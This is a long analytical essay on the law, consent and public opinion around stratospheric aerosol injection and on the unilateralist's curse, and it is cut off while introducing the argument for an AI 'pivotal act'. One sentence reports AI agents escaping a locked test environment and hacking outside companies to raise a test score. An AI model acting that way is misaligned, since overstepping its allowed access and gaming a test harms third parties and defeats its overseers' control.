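A state that stays in its own airspace and means no harm would most clearly break the law by starting a large programme without assessing its effects abroad. Its neighbours could prove this breach without proving any damage. In 2015 the International Court of Justice ruled against Costa Rica for building a road along the river it shares with Nicaragua without an impact assessment, even though Nicaragua had not shown that the road caused significant harm. Nicaragua received a declaration that it was right, but no compensation.

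A more careful state could publish an assessment, notify its neighbours, consult them in good faith and then go ahead over their objections. In 1957 arbitrators let France divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, without Spain's consent, because the duty to consult did not give Spain a veto. By the same reasoning, the neighbours' refusal alone would not make SAI unlawful. They would have to show that the state had been careless, and their best evidence might be a badly designed programme, such as one that injected aerosols only in the northern hemisphere after scientists had warned that this could cause drought in the Sahel.

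## Public opinion, consent and the Global South

A state that assessed the effects of SAI, consulted its neighbours and then deployed it despite their objections might be acting lawfully. Many people would still call the deployment illegitimate, meaning that the state had no right to decide for everyone else. They disagree about what would give it that right, and the main candidates are the consent of states, the consent of the affected peoples, a fair procedure and a fair outcome.

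### One deployment, four verdicts

Suppose the world consists of ten countries with ten million people each. Compared with today, cooling is worth $100 a year to each person in nine of the countries, but costs each person in the tenth $300 a year because the rains there become less reliable. The gains total $9 billion a year and the losses $3 billion.

If consent must come from states, and nine of ten governments support a solar geoengineering programme, the tenth can block it under a unanimity rule but would be outvoted under majority rule. The tenth government might also agree in return for a loan or a new port, without asking the farmers who would lose their rain.

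For that reason, some people want the consent of the affected peoples themselves. The best-developed version is free, prior and informed consent, a principle in the UN's 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Governments that endorse the declaration accept that they should consult Indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their consent before adopting measures that may affect them. The declaration is not binding, and governments dispute whether a refusal is final. The principle works best for projects like mines, which a company can put elsewhere or abandon. Stratospheric aerosol would affect every people on Earth, so if each had a veto, at least one would almost certainly use it, perhaps in one of the nine countries that gain.

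Supporters of fair procedure ask only that the tenth country have accurate information, a role in drafting the proposal, an equal vote and a way to appeal. They think the decision could then bind that country even if it lost the vote, much as an election binds the losing side. But a country on the edge of the rain belt that would lose rain might be outvoted every time, whereas a party that loses an election can hope to win the next one.

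People who judge by outcomes disagree about the programme. Those who add up gains and losses would approve, since the gains are three times the losses. But someone who insists that nobody end up worse off would approve only if the nine countries paid the tenth at least $3 billion of their $9 billion gain. Whether the tenth country is worse off also depends on the baseline. If warming without SAI would have cost it $400 a person, the programme has left it $100 a person better off.

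Requiring consent has the side effect of protecting whatever is already happening. Nobody asked the people of the Sahel to agree to global warming, and a veto over cooling would give them no power over other countries' emissions. Someone who thinks causing a drought is worse than failing to prevent one may accept this. That position is harder for large emitters to defend, because they would be responsible for the harm either way.

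### What people say in surveys

Surveys can show whether the governments and campaigners who claim to speak for the public hold views close to the public's, but answering a survey is not the same as giving consent.

*Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies* (Baum, Fritz and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, which questioned 30,284 people online in 30 countries between August and December 2022. About 10,000 read short texts on SAI and two other ways of reflecting sunlight, while the rest read about removing carbon dioxide. *Demographics shape public preferences for carbon dioxide removal and solar geoengineering interventions* reports average support for SAI of 3.33 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is full support. Support was slightly higher for the other two solar methods and much higher for planting forests, at 4.43.

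Support was much higher in poorer countries. Baum, in *Global Surveys Challenge Assumptions on Public Opinion of SRM* (2025), gives these answers to a question about broad deployment of SAI:

| | Middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fully support | 32% | 13% |
| Somewhat support | 30% | 27% |
| Neither | 20% | 27% |
| Somewhat reject | 10% | 18% |
| Fully reject | 8% | 15% |

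Age seems to account for much of the difference. Respondents averaged 37 years old in the Global South and 45 in the Global North, and when Baum and colleagues controlled for each country's average age, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. But this analysis compared 30 national averages, and younger countries differ from older ones in many other ways. Respondents in the Global South were also more worried about climate change, and 53% had recently experienced a major natural disaster, compared with 33% in the North.

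Respondents in the Global South worried more than Northern respondents that solar geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions and leave poor countries with more of the risk. Northern respondents worried more about side effects.

*Public opinion about solar radiation management* (Contzen, Perlaviciute and colleagues, 2024), a study of 20 countries, also found higher acceptance in the Global South, but described the general mood as conditional and reluctant. Two-thirds of its 6,831 participants were students, and only five of the countries were in the Global South. According to Environmental Psychology Groningen's *What does the general public think about solar radiation modification*, people accepted the technology less if they expected its costs and benefits to fall unequally.

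These surveys are good evidence against the assumption that people in the Global South reject SAI outright, but poor evidence about the views of those with most to lose. The 30-country survey included no low-income countries and none of the six Sahel countries that fared badly in the Royal Society's simulation of a northern-hemisphere programme. An online survey also misses people without internet access, who in many countries include the poorest farmers.

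### Why the answers are soft

Baum reports that 75–80% of respondents typically know little or nothing about solar geoengineering. *Social attitudes towards climate interventions* (Sovacool, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) analyses surveys of about 1,000 people each in Austria, Germany, Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Centre for Future Generations' *What Europeans think about solar radiation modification* reports that 75% of respondents in Austria and more than 65% in the UK had never heard of SAI. Baum and colleagues warn that their results could be "pseudo-opinions", formed on the spot when people are asked.

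The wording of a question can also strongly affect the results. About a third of respondents in the 30-country survey supported an international ban, which Baum presents as a sign that few people want a non-use agreement. But respondents were choosing policies they would support before "using these types of technologies", and the option was a ban or moratorium on technologies "deemed risky". People who opposed any use of SAI had to answer a question that assumed its use, so the one-third figure may understate support for a ban.

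American results vary even more. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,076 people in which 32.6% supported further research and 43.7% opposed it. Half of Democrats supported research, but only 19% of Republicans did. Earlier surveys had found 72% and 81% in favour. Buck and colleagues caution against concluding that support has collapsed, because the introductory text in their survey listed several risks. However, they based that text on one from a 2023 study in which 50.3% of Americans supported research, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

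About 21% of respondents also thought it somewhat or completely true that the US government was already spraying chemicals from aircraft to counteract global warming, and another 50% were unsure. These respondents may have taken "further research" to mean continuing a secret program. People who believed in chemtrails were less likely to support research, even after Buck and colleagues controlled for politics and religion.

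Yet only 1.3% mentioned chemtrails or spraying when asked what first came to mind, so most believers do not seem especially committed. Buck and colleagues interpret the belief as a distorted form of ordinary environmental worry about pollution and unaccountable companies. If they are right, telling people they are misinformed will not help much, because it does not address their worry about who is in control.

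### After 17 hours of discussion

Deliberative studies try to overcome these problems by giving people time to learn and argue before they answer. In autumn 2025, 52 people from across the UK spent more than 17 hours on the subject, heard from 19 specialists and received £325 each. Hopkins Van Mil, the consultancy that ran the sessions, reported the results in *Solar radiation modification: a public dialogue* (2026).

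Most participants started out knowing nothing about solar geoengineering, and some thought it was science fiction. By the end, many strongly supported research, especially computer modelling, provided it followed ethical rules. They were divided over outdoor experiments and wary of deployment, which many came to see as a last resort but only a few ruled out completely. Participants in the SPICE workshops had similarly distinguished between research and use.

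The participants wanted a global body and the local community to approve any outdoor experiment, and said that the North must not use the South as a testing ground. Their conditions for deployment were a global system of governance and monitoring, and no harm to any country or region. In the ten-country example, the last condition would rule out the programme unless compensation covered the tenth country's losses.

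Learning does not remove every bias. One participant said that hearing from a scientist in the field "turned my whole mind in favour of it", and different speakers might have had a different effect. The organisers recruited from people who had volunteered for earlier exercises of this kind. The Natural Environment Research Council, which commissioned the dialogue, is also spending £10.5 million on modelling the technology. The 52 participants were all British residents, so they cannot consent on behalf of anyone in Mali.

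Researchers have studied public opinion on solar geoengineering less in the Global South than in the North, but Baum and colleagues ran 44 focus groups with 323 people in 22 countries. Participants in the South expressed both more hope and deeper concern than those in the North. People in many of the groups wanted to be involved but doubted that anyone would let them play a meaningful part.

### The most exposed countries disagree

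One argument for research in the Global South is that hot, poor countries suffer most from warming, so they could gain most from cooling and lose most from a bad programme. Quagraine, Abiodun and Essien-Baidoo (2025), in *Africa must lead the governance of solar radiation management*, warn that decisions made elsewhere could shape Africa's climate. They want Africa to move from "passive recipient to active leader" in research, governance and public engagement.

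Most research on solar geoengineering happens outside the Global South. The Global North receives about 97% of the field's traceable funding. The United States, Britain and Germany account for more than 60% of the times that a country appears in studies of public opinion on climate intervention, according to Baum and colleagues. They tried to correct this with their own survey, but all four of them worked at universities in Denmark, Britain or the United States.

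The Degrees Initiative, a British charity, tries to narrow the gap by paying teams in the Global South to model how SAI would affect their own regions. Local researchers can ask questions that others might overlook. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (January'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) lists a study by Folly Serge Tomety, Babatunde Abiodun and others on the waters off Angola and Namibia. They found that SAI would offset most of the upper-ocean warming there, but that the benefits would be uneven. Such regional findings are more useful than a global average to a government that depends on fishing.

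Chukwumerije Okereke, a professor of global governance, and Nnimmo Bassey, who directs the Health of Mother Earth Foundation, think this kind of inclusion serves other people's interests. In *Africa is not a solar geoengineering test site* (2025), they argue that African researchers provide "knowledge, data, and legitimacy" while people elsewhere make the real decisions. They see possible outdoor tests as part of a long history of harmful medical and agricultural experiments on Black people. They also object that rich countries are paying for this research while failing to deliver the climate finance they promised.

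Okereke's *Exploitation cycle* says that in 2022, representatives of the Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative told African climate negotiators that solar geoengineering could quickly and cheaply reverse rising temperatures, while insisting that they were impartial. Campaigners are similarly suspicious of the Degrees Initiative. Geoengineering Monitor's *Degrees of deception* calls the initiative's research a stepping stone to outdoor experiments. The Hands Off Mother Earth! Alliance's *Don’t Geoengineer Africa* urges African governments to ban all geoengineering technologies.

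Okereke and Bassey name no planned test of SAI in Africa, and the Degrees Initiative's teams work with computer models, so calling Africa a "test site" expresses a fear more than it describes what is happening now. The fear is reasonable, because Make Sunsets released sulfur dioxide in Mexico without permission. Baum reports that Mexicans in a later survey were nevertheless more favourable to SAI than Britons or Americans, though they also thought national regulation very important.

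Exposure to warming does not reliably predict which side a country takes. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas and cyclones, has called for non-use. Hassan attributes this to fear of unilateral deployment and "climate colonialism". In Africa, the ministers' rejection contrasts with the surveys, which found considerable public support in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa as part of the Southern sample. The ministers had more time to consider the politics than people who had just read a short text. They are also the people other governments would have to ask if states had to consent.

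### Taking part without being able to refuse

Quagraine and Okereke disagree partly about what participation can achieve. A country with its own modellers can check a powerful state's claims, spot a design that would dry out the country's own farmland, and bargain for a better one. But it still cannot stop the aircraft or take its objection to a body that could forbid the flights.

Any consultation can be judged simply by what happens if the answer is no. Alameda's council could end an experiment because it controlled the site. A scientist on an advisory board can usually only object or resign. Resigning puts some pressure on the organisers if they need that scientist's name to make the project respectable. Okereke and Bassey's point about legitimacy therefore also implies that the scientist has some leverage, but only if others refuse to take the vacant place.

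Hassan makes a related distinction, writing that the most affected countries should be "not just consulted, but empowered" to shape any non-use agreement. She also applies it to her own side, acknowledging that DSG is a Northern organisation with philanthropic funding.

Indigenous peoples face the same problem within countries. The Centre for Future Generations reports that respondents from Indigenous and ethnic minority groups were more open to small trials, whereas the Saami Council rejected one outright. Only about 3% of the European sample identified as belonging to either group, perhaps 400 people across 14 countries. That is too few to establish what the Saami think, and an even weaker basis for overriding the council that represents them.

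### What consent would require

Consent in something like the Indigenous sense is workable for an outdoor experiment. Researchers could ask the host community before choosing a site, explain what the results might lead to, and accept a refusal as final there, since they could usually go somewhere else. A community that agreed to a trial would not have agreed to deployment. Such consent matters for projects like ARIA's ice-thickening trials in Nunavut, a mostly Inuit territory of Canada, because a British agency is paying for work on another people's land.

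Nobody could ask eight billion people about deployment, so governments or other representatives would have to decide, and the outcome would depend heavily on the voting rule. Under Weitzman's rule with a three-quarters majority, opponents need more than 25% of the votes to block an increase in cooling. Africa has about 18% of the world's population, so it could not block an increase on its own if votes were allocated by population. If each UN member had one vote, Africa's 54 states would hold 28% of the votes and could block an increase by voting together. A veto for the most exposed countries, such as Biermann and colleagues want, would protect those countries under either system, but it would also let a few governments deny cooling to others who badly needed it.

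People should also be able to withdraw their consent, and SAI makes that difficult. Once a programme had passed Parker and Irvine's 0.4°C threshold, a country that changed its mind could safely ask only for a gradual phase-out. The most important vote would therefore have to come before the programme reached that size, when there would still be little evidence of its regional effects.

The tenth country would also need compensation that did not depend on proving what caused its drought. Governments could set up a fund that paid out whenever rainfall fell below an agreed level. This would cost more than paying only for harm caused by SAI, since it would also cover natural droughts, but farmers would not have to wait a decade for scientists to identify the cause.

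None of this would bind a powerful state that refused to join. One participant in the British dialogue thought that if the United States decided to deploy, "they would just do it". A formal refusal by the most exposed countries could still make it harder for such a state to claim to be acting on their behalf, and easier for other governments to justify sanctions.

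## Acting on one's own judgment: the unilateralist's curse

A state might also deploy SAI against other countries' wishes because it believed everyone would benefit. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives such a state a statistical reason to doubt its judgment. In its example, twenty advanced nations could each cool the planet with sulfate. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates a net benefit and goes ahead. This can go wrong even if no nation is selfish or careless, because the nation that acts has the most favourable of the twenty estimates, which is probably too favourable.

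Bostrom and his co-authors use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises when several actors want the same good result, each judges separately whether a step would help, and each can take the step alone. The most optimistic actor then decides whether it happens, so harmful steps happen too often. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

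The paper's clearest historical case is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there. In 1859 one of them, the landowner Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The numbers

In the model, each of *N* actors wants to act only if the true value of the act is positive. Nobody knows that value, so each relies on an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

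Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly favours the act if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability *p* of 0.159. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each actor independently has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to deploy, the chance that at least one does so is 29% with two actors, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though each actor's judgment is no worse. If five actors decided by majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is only about 3%.

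The curse is strongest for acts that are moderately bad relative to the typical error. At a true value of −3, at least one of five actors would go ahead less than 1% of the time.

Governments considering SAI would probably make some of the same mistakes, because they would rely on many of the same climate models and the same records of Pinatubo. If any two actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5 rather than being independent, the chance that at least one acts falls to 25% with two actors, 41% with five and 54% with ten. But a majority vote among five becomes less reliable, and approves the harmful act 11% of the time.

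The table compares four ways for five actors to decide whether to act. The harmful act has a true value of −1, and the good act has a true value of +1.

| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead, independent errors | Harmful act goes ahead, correlated errors | Good act blocked, independent errors | Good act blocked, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any actor can start it | 58% | 41% | 0.01% | 1.5% |
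| A majority decides | 3% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| They average their estimates | 1.3% | 10% | 1.3% | 10% |
| Any actor can veto it | 0.01% | 1.5% | 58% | 41% |

Correlated errors make the five actors behave more like one. If all five made exactly the same error, every figure in the table would be 16%. Adding more actors does not solve this, because averaging removes only the errors they do not share. At a correlation of 0.5, even a very large group that averaged its estimates would approve the harmful act about 8% of the time.

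### Why the free driver is a different problem

Even if everyone knew exactly what SAI would do, a free driver would still want more cooling than other countries do. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, the actors disagree only because they make different errors, so perfect information would end the dispute.

The two problems therefore need different remedies. Sharing evidence could stop a government that had overlooked a risk to the monsoon, but it would not change the mind of one that understood the risk and preferred a cooler climate anyway. Stopping that government would take a payment, a binding vote or a threat. In practice, the state that deployed first could easily be both unusually keen on cooling and unusually optimistic about its side effects.

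### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that the actors pool their data and reasoning. This works well when it is possible, but some actors may not know that the others exist, and people often still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Discussion can also make a group's judgment worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains that people often keep quiet about what they know, either because earlier speakers supported a different view or because they fear disapproval. The actors would avoid part of this problem if they wrote down their estimates before anyone spoke.

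The second remedy needs no communication. An actor's choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so each actor should consider how good the act is likely to be if everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor should then act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two actors, or above 1 if there are four. With four actors, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that someone carries out an act worth −1 from about 50% to 9%, while an act worth +1 still happens 94% of the time.

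People do not seem to make this adjustment. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on such decisions, some with elected policymakers. In one, a group looked for a reward in one of two boxes, and opened box A unless at least one player insisted on box B. Each player received a private hint with a stated chance of being right, and chose in advance how reliable a hint had to be before acting on it. In Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a simulation that approximates the results, players in groups of three require about 76% confidence, close to the best threshold of 75%. Players in groups of ten still require about 76%, when they should require 90%.

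The third remedy is for actors to let the group decide, even if they still think the group is wrong. They could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, since it reduces five decision-makers to one. A real example is the moratorium on some genetic engineering research that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974, which held until the Asilomar meeting.

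All three remedies are ways of following what Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity. It applies to people who act for the common good and could start or block something alone. They should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group no longer acts, or fails to act, too often.

### Would careful reasoning be enough?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the curse depends on actors following their first impressions. In its example, scientists decide separately whether to publish a risky paper. If the others would all publish whenever they thought it wise, their silence means they all thought it unwise, so a scientist who favours publication should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, silence no longer reveals what anyone thinks, and each scientist again relies on a private impression.

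The game-theoretic solution is for each scientist who favours publication to publish with some probability. With 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, that probability should be about 15%. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then appears 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all the scientists follow their impressions, and a good paper goes unpublished 18% of the time.

If good and harmful papers are equally common, this group is wrong about 30% of the time. One scientist deciding for everyone would be wrong 25% of the time, and a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Careful private reasoning is therefore much better than following first impressions, but it is still far less accurate than a vote.

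### When conformity goes wrong

The most common objection to the principle is that history has often proved lone dissenters right. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The published version discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it.

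Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that adopting the principle could make a society that is already too deferential worse off. Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, thinks societies are normally too deferential already, because dissenters risk punishment, lost funding and disapproval. His examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov.

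These examples weaken the argument less than one might expect from their number. Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, did not share an aim with the slaveholders, so the model does not apply to her. Petrov's decision not to report a missile attack is closer to vetoing an action than to starting one. Semmelweis is a better example, because other doctors also wanted their patients to live but rejected his advice to disinfect their hands. But he could test it in one hospital and see within months whether fewer patients died. Nobody could test the regional effects of SAI so quickly or on so few people.

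Vetoes create the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues note that if any one member can block a plan, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic member's estimate. Davis (2020), in *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*, applies this to censorship, arguing that a reviewer who can block a post alone acts as unilaterally as an author who publishes one alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation* gives the example of ten fund managers who must all approve a grant. With the errors used above, they would block a good proposal 82% of the time.

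A moratorium on SAI that needed every government's consent to lift would have the same defect on a much larger scale. This does not settle whether the most exposed countries should have a veto, since the main purpose of that veto would be to protect their interests, not to produce the most accurate estimate.

A vote also cannot correct a bias that the voters share. Suppose everyone overestimates the act's value by 1, in addition to the random errors. A majority of the five would then have a 50% chance of approving an act worth −1, and so would a group that averaged its estimates. One commenter on Hornbein's post describes a population in which 90% take their opinion from the same guru. Their agreement looks like broad support but reflects only one person's judgment. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", so that they keep forming independent views but let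 the group make important decisions.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the model but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to detect dangers. Armstrong also doubts that a single city would start a geoengineering project against the world's wishes, and expects international negotiations to make governments share their estimates.

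He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. SAI falls into all three categories, so governments have less reason to assume that existing institutions will catch a mistake.

### A state, a startup and a scientist

A state that favours stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) should ask how many others could have started it and why they have not. If states' errors in judging SAI are independent, the model gives an 82% chance of a harmful deployment when all ten states on Horton and colleagues' list could act, and 29% when only the two superpowers could. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody knows the true value of SAI or how badly governments would misjudge it.

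Other states' inaction is also weak evidence if they have never studied the question. A government should lower its own estimate much more when others have examined the same plan and rejected it because of the risks.

Research could lessen or worsen the curse. If it spread the ability to deploy from two states to ten without improving anyone's estimates, the chance of a harmful deployment would rise from 29% to 82%. If it also halved the typical error, the chance would instead fall to 21%. This favours research into the effects of SAI over research that mainly makes deployment easier.

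A vote among the states capable of solar geoengineering would leave out most of the people affected. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it could also be biased towards action, because a state that thought the idea was bad might never have developed the capability, and so would have no vote. They also doubt that a state should vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result.

The curse applies to a startup at two stages. Its founders may have started the company because they were unusually optimistic about the technology, and they then need only one government to share their optimism. A company like Stardust could offer its system to many governments and sell it to the most enthusiastic. Armstrong defends entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, but that defence is strongest when the losses fall mainly on the company and its investors. A failed SAI programme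 could harm people who had never heard of the company. The founders should therefore want critics to see their evidence early, but non-disclosure agreements make that harder.

For a scientist, the hardest part of this problem is that publication cannot be undone. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, discusses a team that built the horsepox virus from commercially made DNA and published the method, which could help someone make its deadly relative, smallpox. Esvelt thinks that if other experts had known of the plan, they could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits, such as building a virus of similar size with no dangerous relative. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* argues that researchers in this position cannot simply ignore the likely uses of their work, though many have tried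 to.

A public vote would not help, because the voters would need to know the secret. Esvelt recommends confidential review before the experiment begins. Before publishing a method for spreading engineered genes through wild populations, he and his colleagues consulted experts from several fields, who agreed that the method would be hard to misuse because the spread is slow and easy to detect and reverse. A scientist who had found a much easier way to deploy SAI could do the same. The reviewers should come from different fields and give their opinions separately, since a panel from the scientist's own laboratory would probably share blind spots.

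## Parallels with unilateral action in AI

The unilateralist's curse applies to any step that one well-meaning actor can take on everyone's behalf, and writers on AI have worried about two such steps. The first is a company training or releasing a powerful AI system, which may impose a risk on the whole world, as a state would by starting SAI. The second is someone using such a system to stop every other dangerous AI project, which AI safety writers call a pivotal act. This would impose a remedy on the whole world, as cooling the planet in an emergency would.

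### A temptation that states resisted

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, wrote its 2023 case study of geoengineering to find out whether people ever leave a valuable technology unused. It looked for cases where an actor could have gained a great deal but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on others. If states had chosen not to use a cheap remedy for global warming, people might also choose not to build human-level AI, even if it were feasible.

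The case study puts the direct cost of SAI at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. It then considers who might deploy SAI. A group of countries would gain the most but would first have to agree. A coastal city could instead build levees for a similar price or less. An oil company might spend a few billion dollars to protect its market but could lose other markets in a backlash. That leaves large countries, each of which would gain about $10 billion a year after costs.

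AI Impacts does not think the usual objections explain why no large country has acted. Moral hazard is hard to assess because governments already cut emissions less than a rational planner would, and large countries often pursue their own interests where the law is unclear. The case study gives more weight to the lack of outdoor experiments, which it attributes to climate scientists as well as campaigners. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and they write the IPCC reports that funding agencies seem to follow.

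The paper lists several similarities between solar geoengineering and AI. In both, the possible benefits are far larger than the direct costs, one actor could affect the whole world, and governance is unclear or missing. Like geoengineering, building human-level AI would probably cost enough to limit the number of actors, but not so much that only the largest countries could afford it. Economic growth and technical progress would let more actors afford either one over time, though the prices of the aircraft used for geoengineering are not falling as fast as computer prices.

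Some of the case study's premises are out of date. By recent estimates, 1°C of cooling would cost a few tens of billions of dollars a year. At $30 billion, the extra cost alone would wipe out a net gain of $10 billion, so a large country may never have had much incentive to deploy by itself. The world would still gain a lot on the case study's figures, but only with an agreement that nobody has reached.

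The case study considers no companies other than oil companies, though Stardust was founded in the month it appeared. It also reports no outdoor stratospheric experiments, although project SATAN and Make Sunsets had both released sulfur dioxide by then. Britain now funds outdoor tests. If the shortage of experiments held states back, that barrier is weakening.

### Why holding back costs an AI company more

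| | SAI | Powerful AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Private profit | Modest: a contractor can earn fees, but nobody can charge the world for a cooler climate | Very large |
| Capable actors | About ten states, perhaps only two against strong opposition | Several companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| Cost trend | Fairly flat | Falling for any given level of ability |
| Visibility | High for a large fleet | Low: outsiders can see a data centre but not what runs inside it |
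| Reversibility | A slow phase-out is possible | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not one it has published |
| How others can stop it | Sanctions, diplomatic pressure, attacks on airfields | Orders from the home government, limits on chip exports, sabotage |

The largest difference between SAI and AI is profit. While nobody is using SAI, a state that refrains loses nothing to its rivals, whereas an AI company that refrains loses customers and staff to companies that carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma and adds that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

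In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stopped. Suppose two companies would each get 3 if both slowed down and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it would get 4 and the other nothing. Each would race, even if they fully agreed about the danger. Sharing evidence, which helps against the unilateralist's curse, would therefore not be enough. AI companies probably face both problems, since a company that profits from releasing a model is also likely to underestimate the risk.

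Small geoengineering experiments also differ from AI tests, because a test of a powerful AI system can hurt outsiders before anyone has released the system. SCoPEx's 2 kg of powder could not have harmed anyone outside the project, and a city council that approved a sea-salt sprayer would have had little to fear from the spray. But according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

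### Trying to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, called for a worldwide mechanism that could slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company offered few specifics beyond a loose comparison with treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine. Anthropic did not offer to pause alone. According to a Fudan University summary, a company that did so would fall behind without making the world much safer, so the proposed pause would bind leading companies in several countries on the same verified terms.

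The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In an early count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

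The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their position resembles the case for preparing SAI before a crisis, and the letter likewise leaves open who would decide when to act. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that the letter understated the danger. He said experts were arguing over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers would immediately close a bridge with such odds of collapse.

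In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, but that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called for a joint framework that third parties could check.

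At the end of November, Anthropic unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Amodei (2026), who announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called it a substantial sacrifice in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but not far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that the offer of an international slowdown is serious.

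Rules that covered every company would do more, though perhaps not enough. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this proposal in the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are this short because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

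Anthropic's delay does not stop OpenAI from training models, just as a non-use agreement would not stop a state outside it from cooling the planet. However, a company that holds back also puts itself at a disadvantage, while a state that renounces SAI mostly does not.

Governments have more power over companies than companies have over one another. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. Horton and colleagues expect that aerospace companies, similarly, would not build an SAI fleet against their own government's wishes. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accordingly suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. Such rules would not apply to Chinese companies.

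### The argument for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has long argued that slowing down only postpones the danger. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for which he wrote much of the AI material, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, writers use it for events that secure a good outcome for humanity or make one much more likely. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but would not count, while raising it from 10% to 90% would. Curing cancer would not count either, because AI would remain as dangerous as before.

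The definition is deliberately narrow. Arbital warns that almost any research can seem relevant to survival through a long enough chain of effects, so a looser definition would let people apply the term to whatever they already wanted to work on.

The argument that somebody must carry out a pivotal act has four steps:

1. A superhuman AI system whose goals differed from its makers' could kill everyone.
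2. Within a few years of the first developer being able to build one, several others could too, because chips are widespread and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods.
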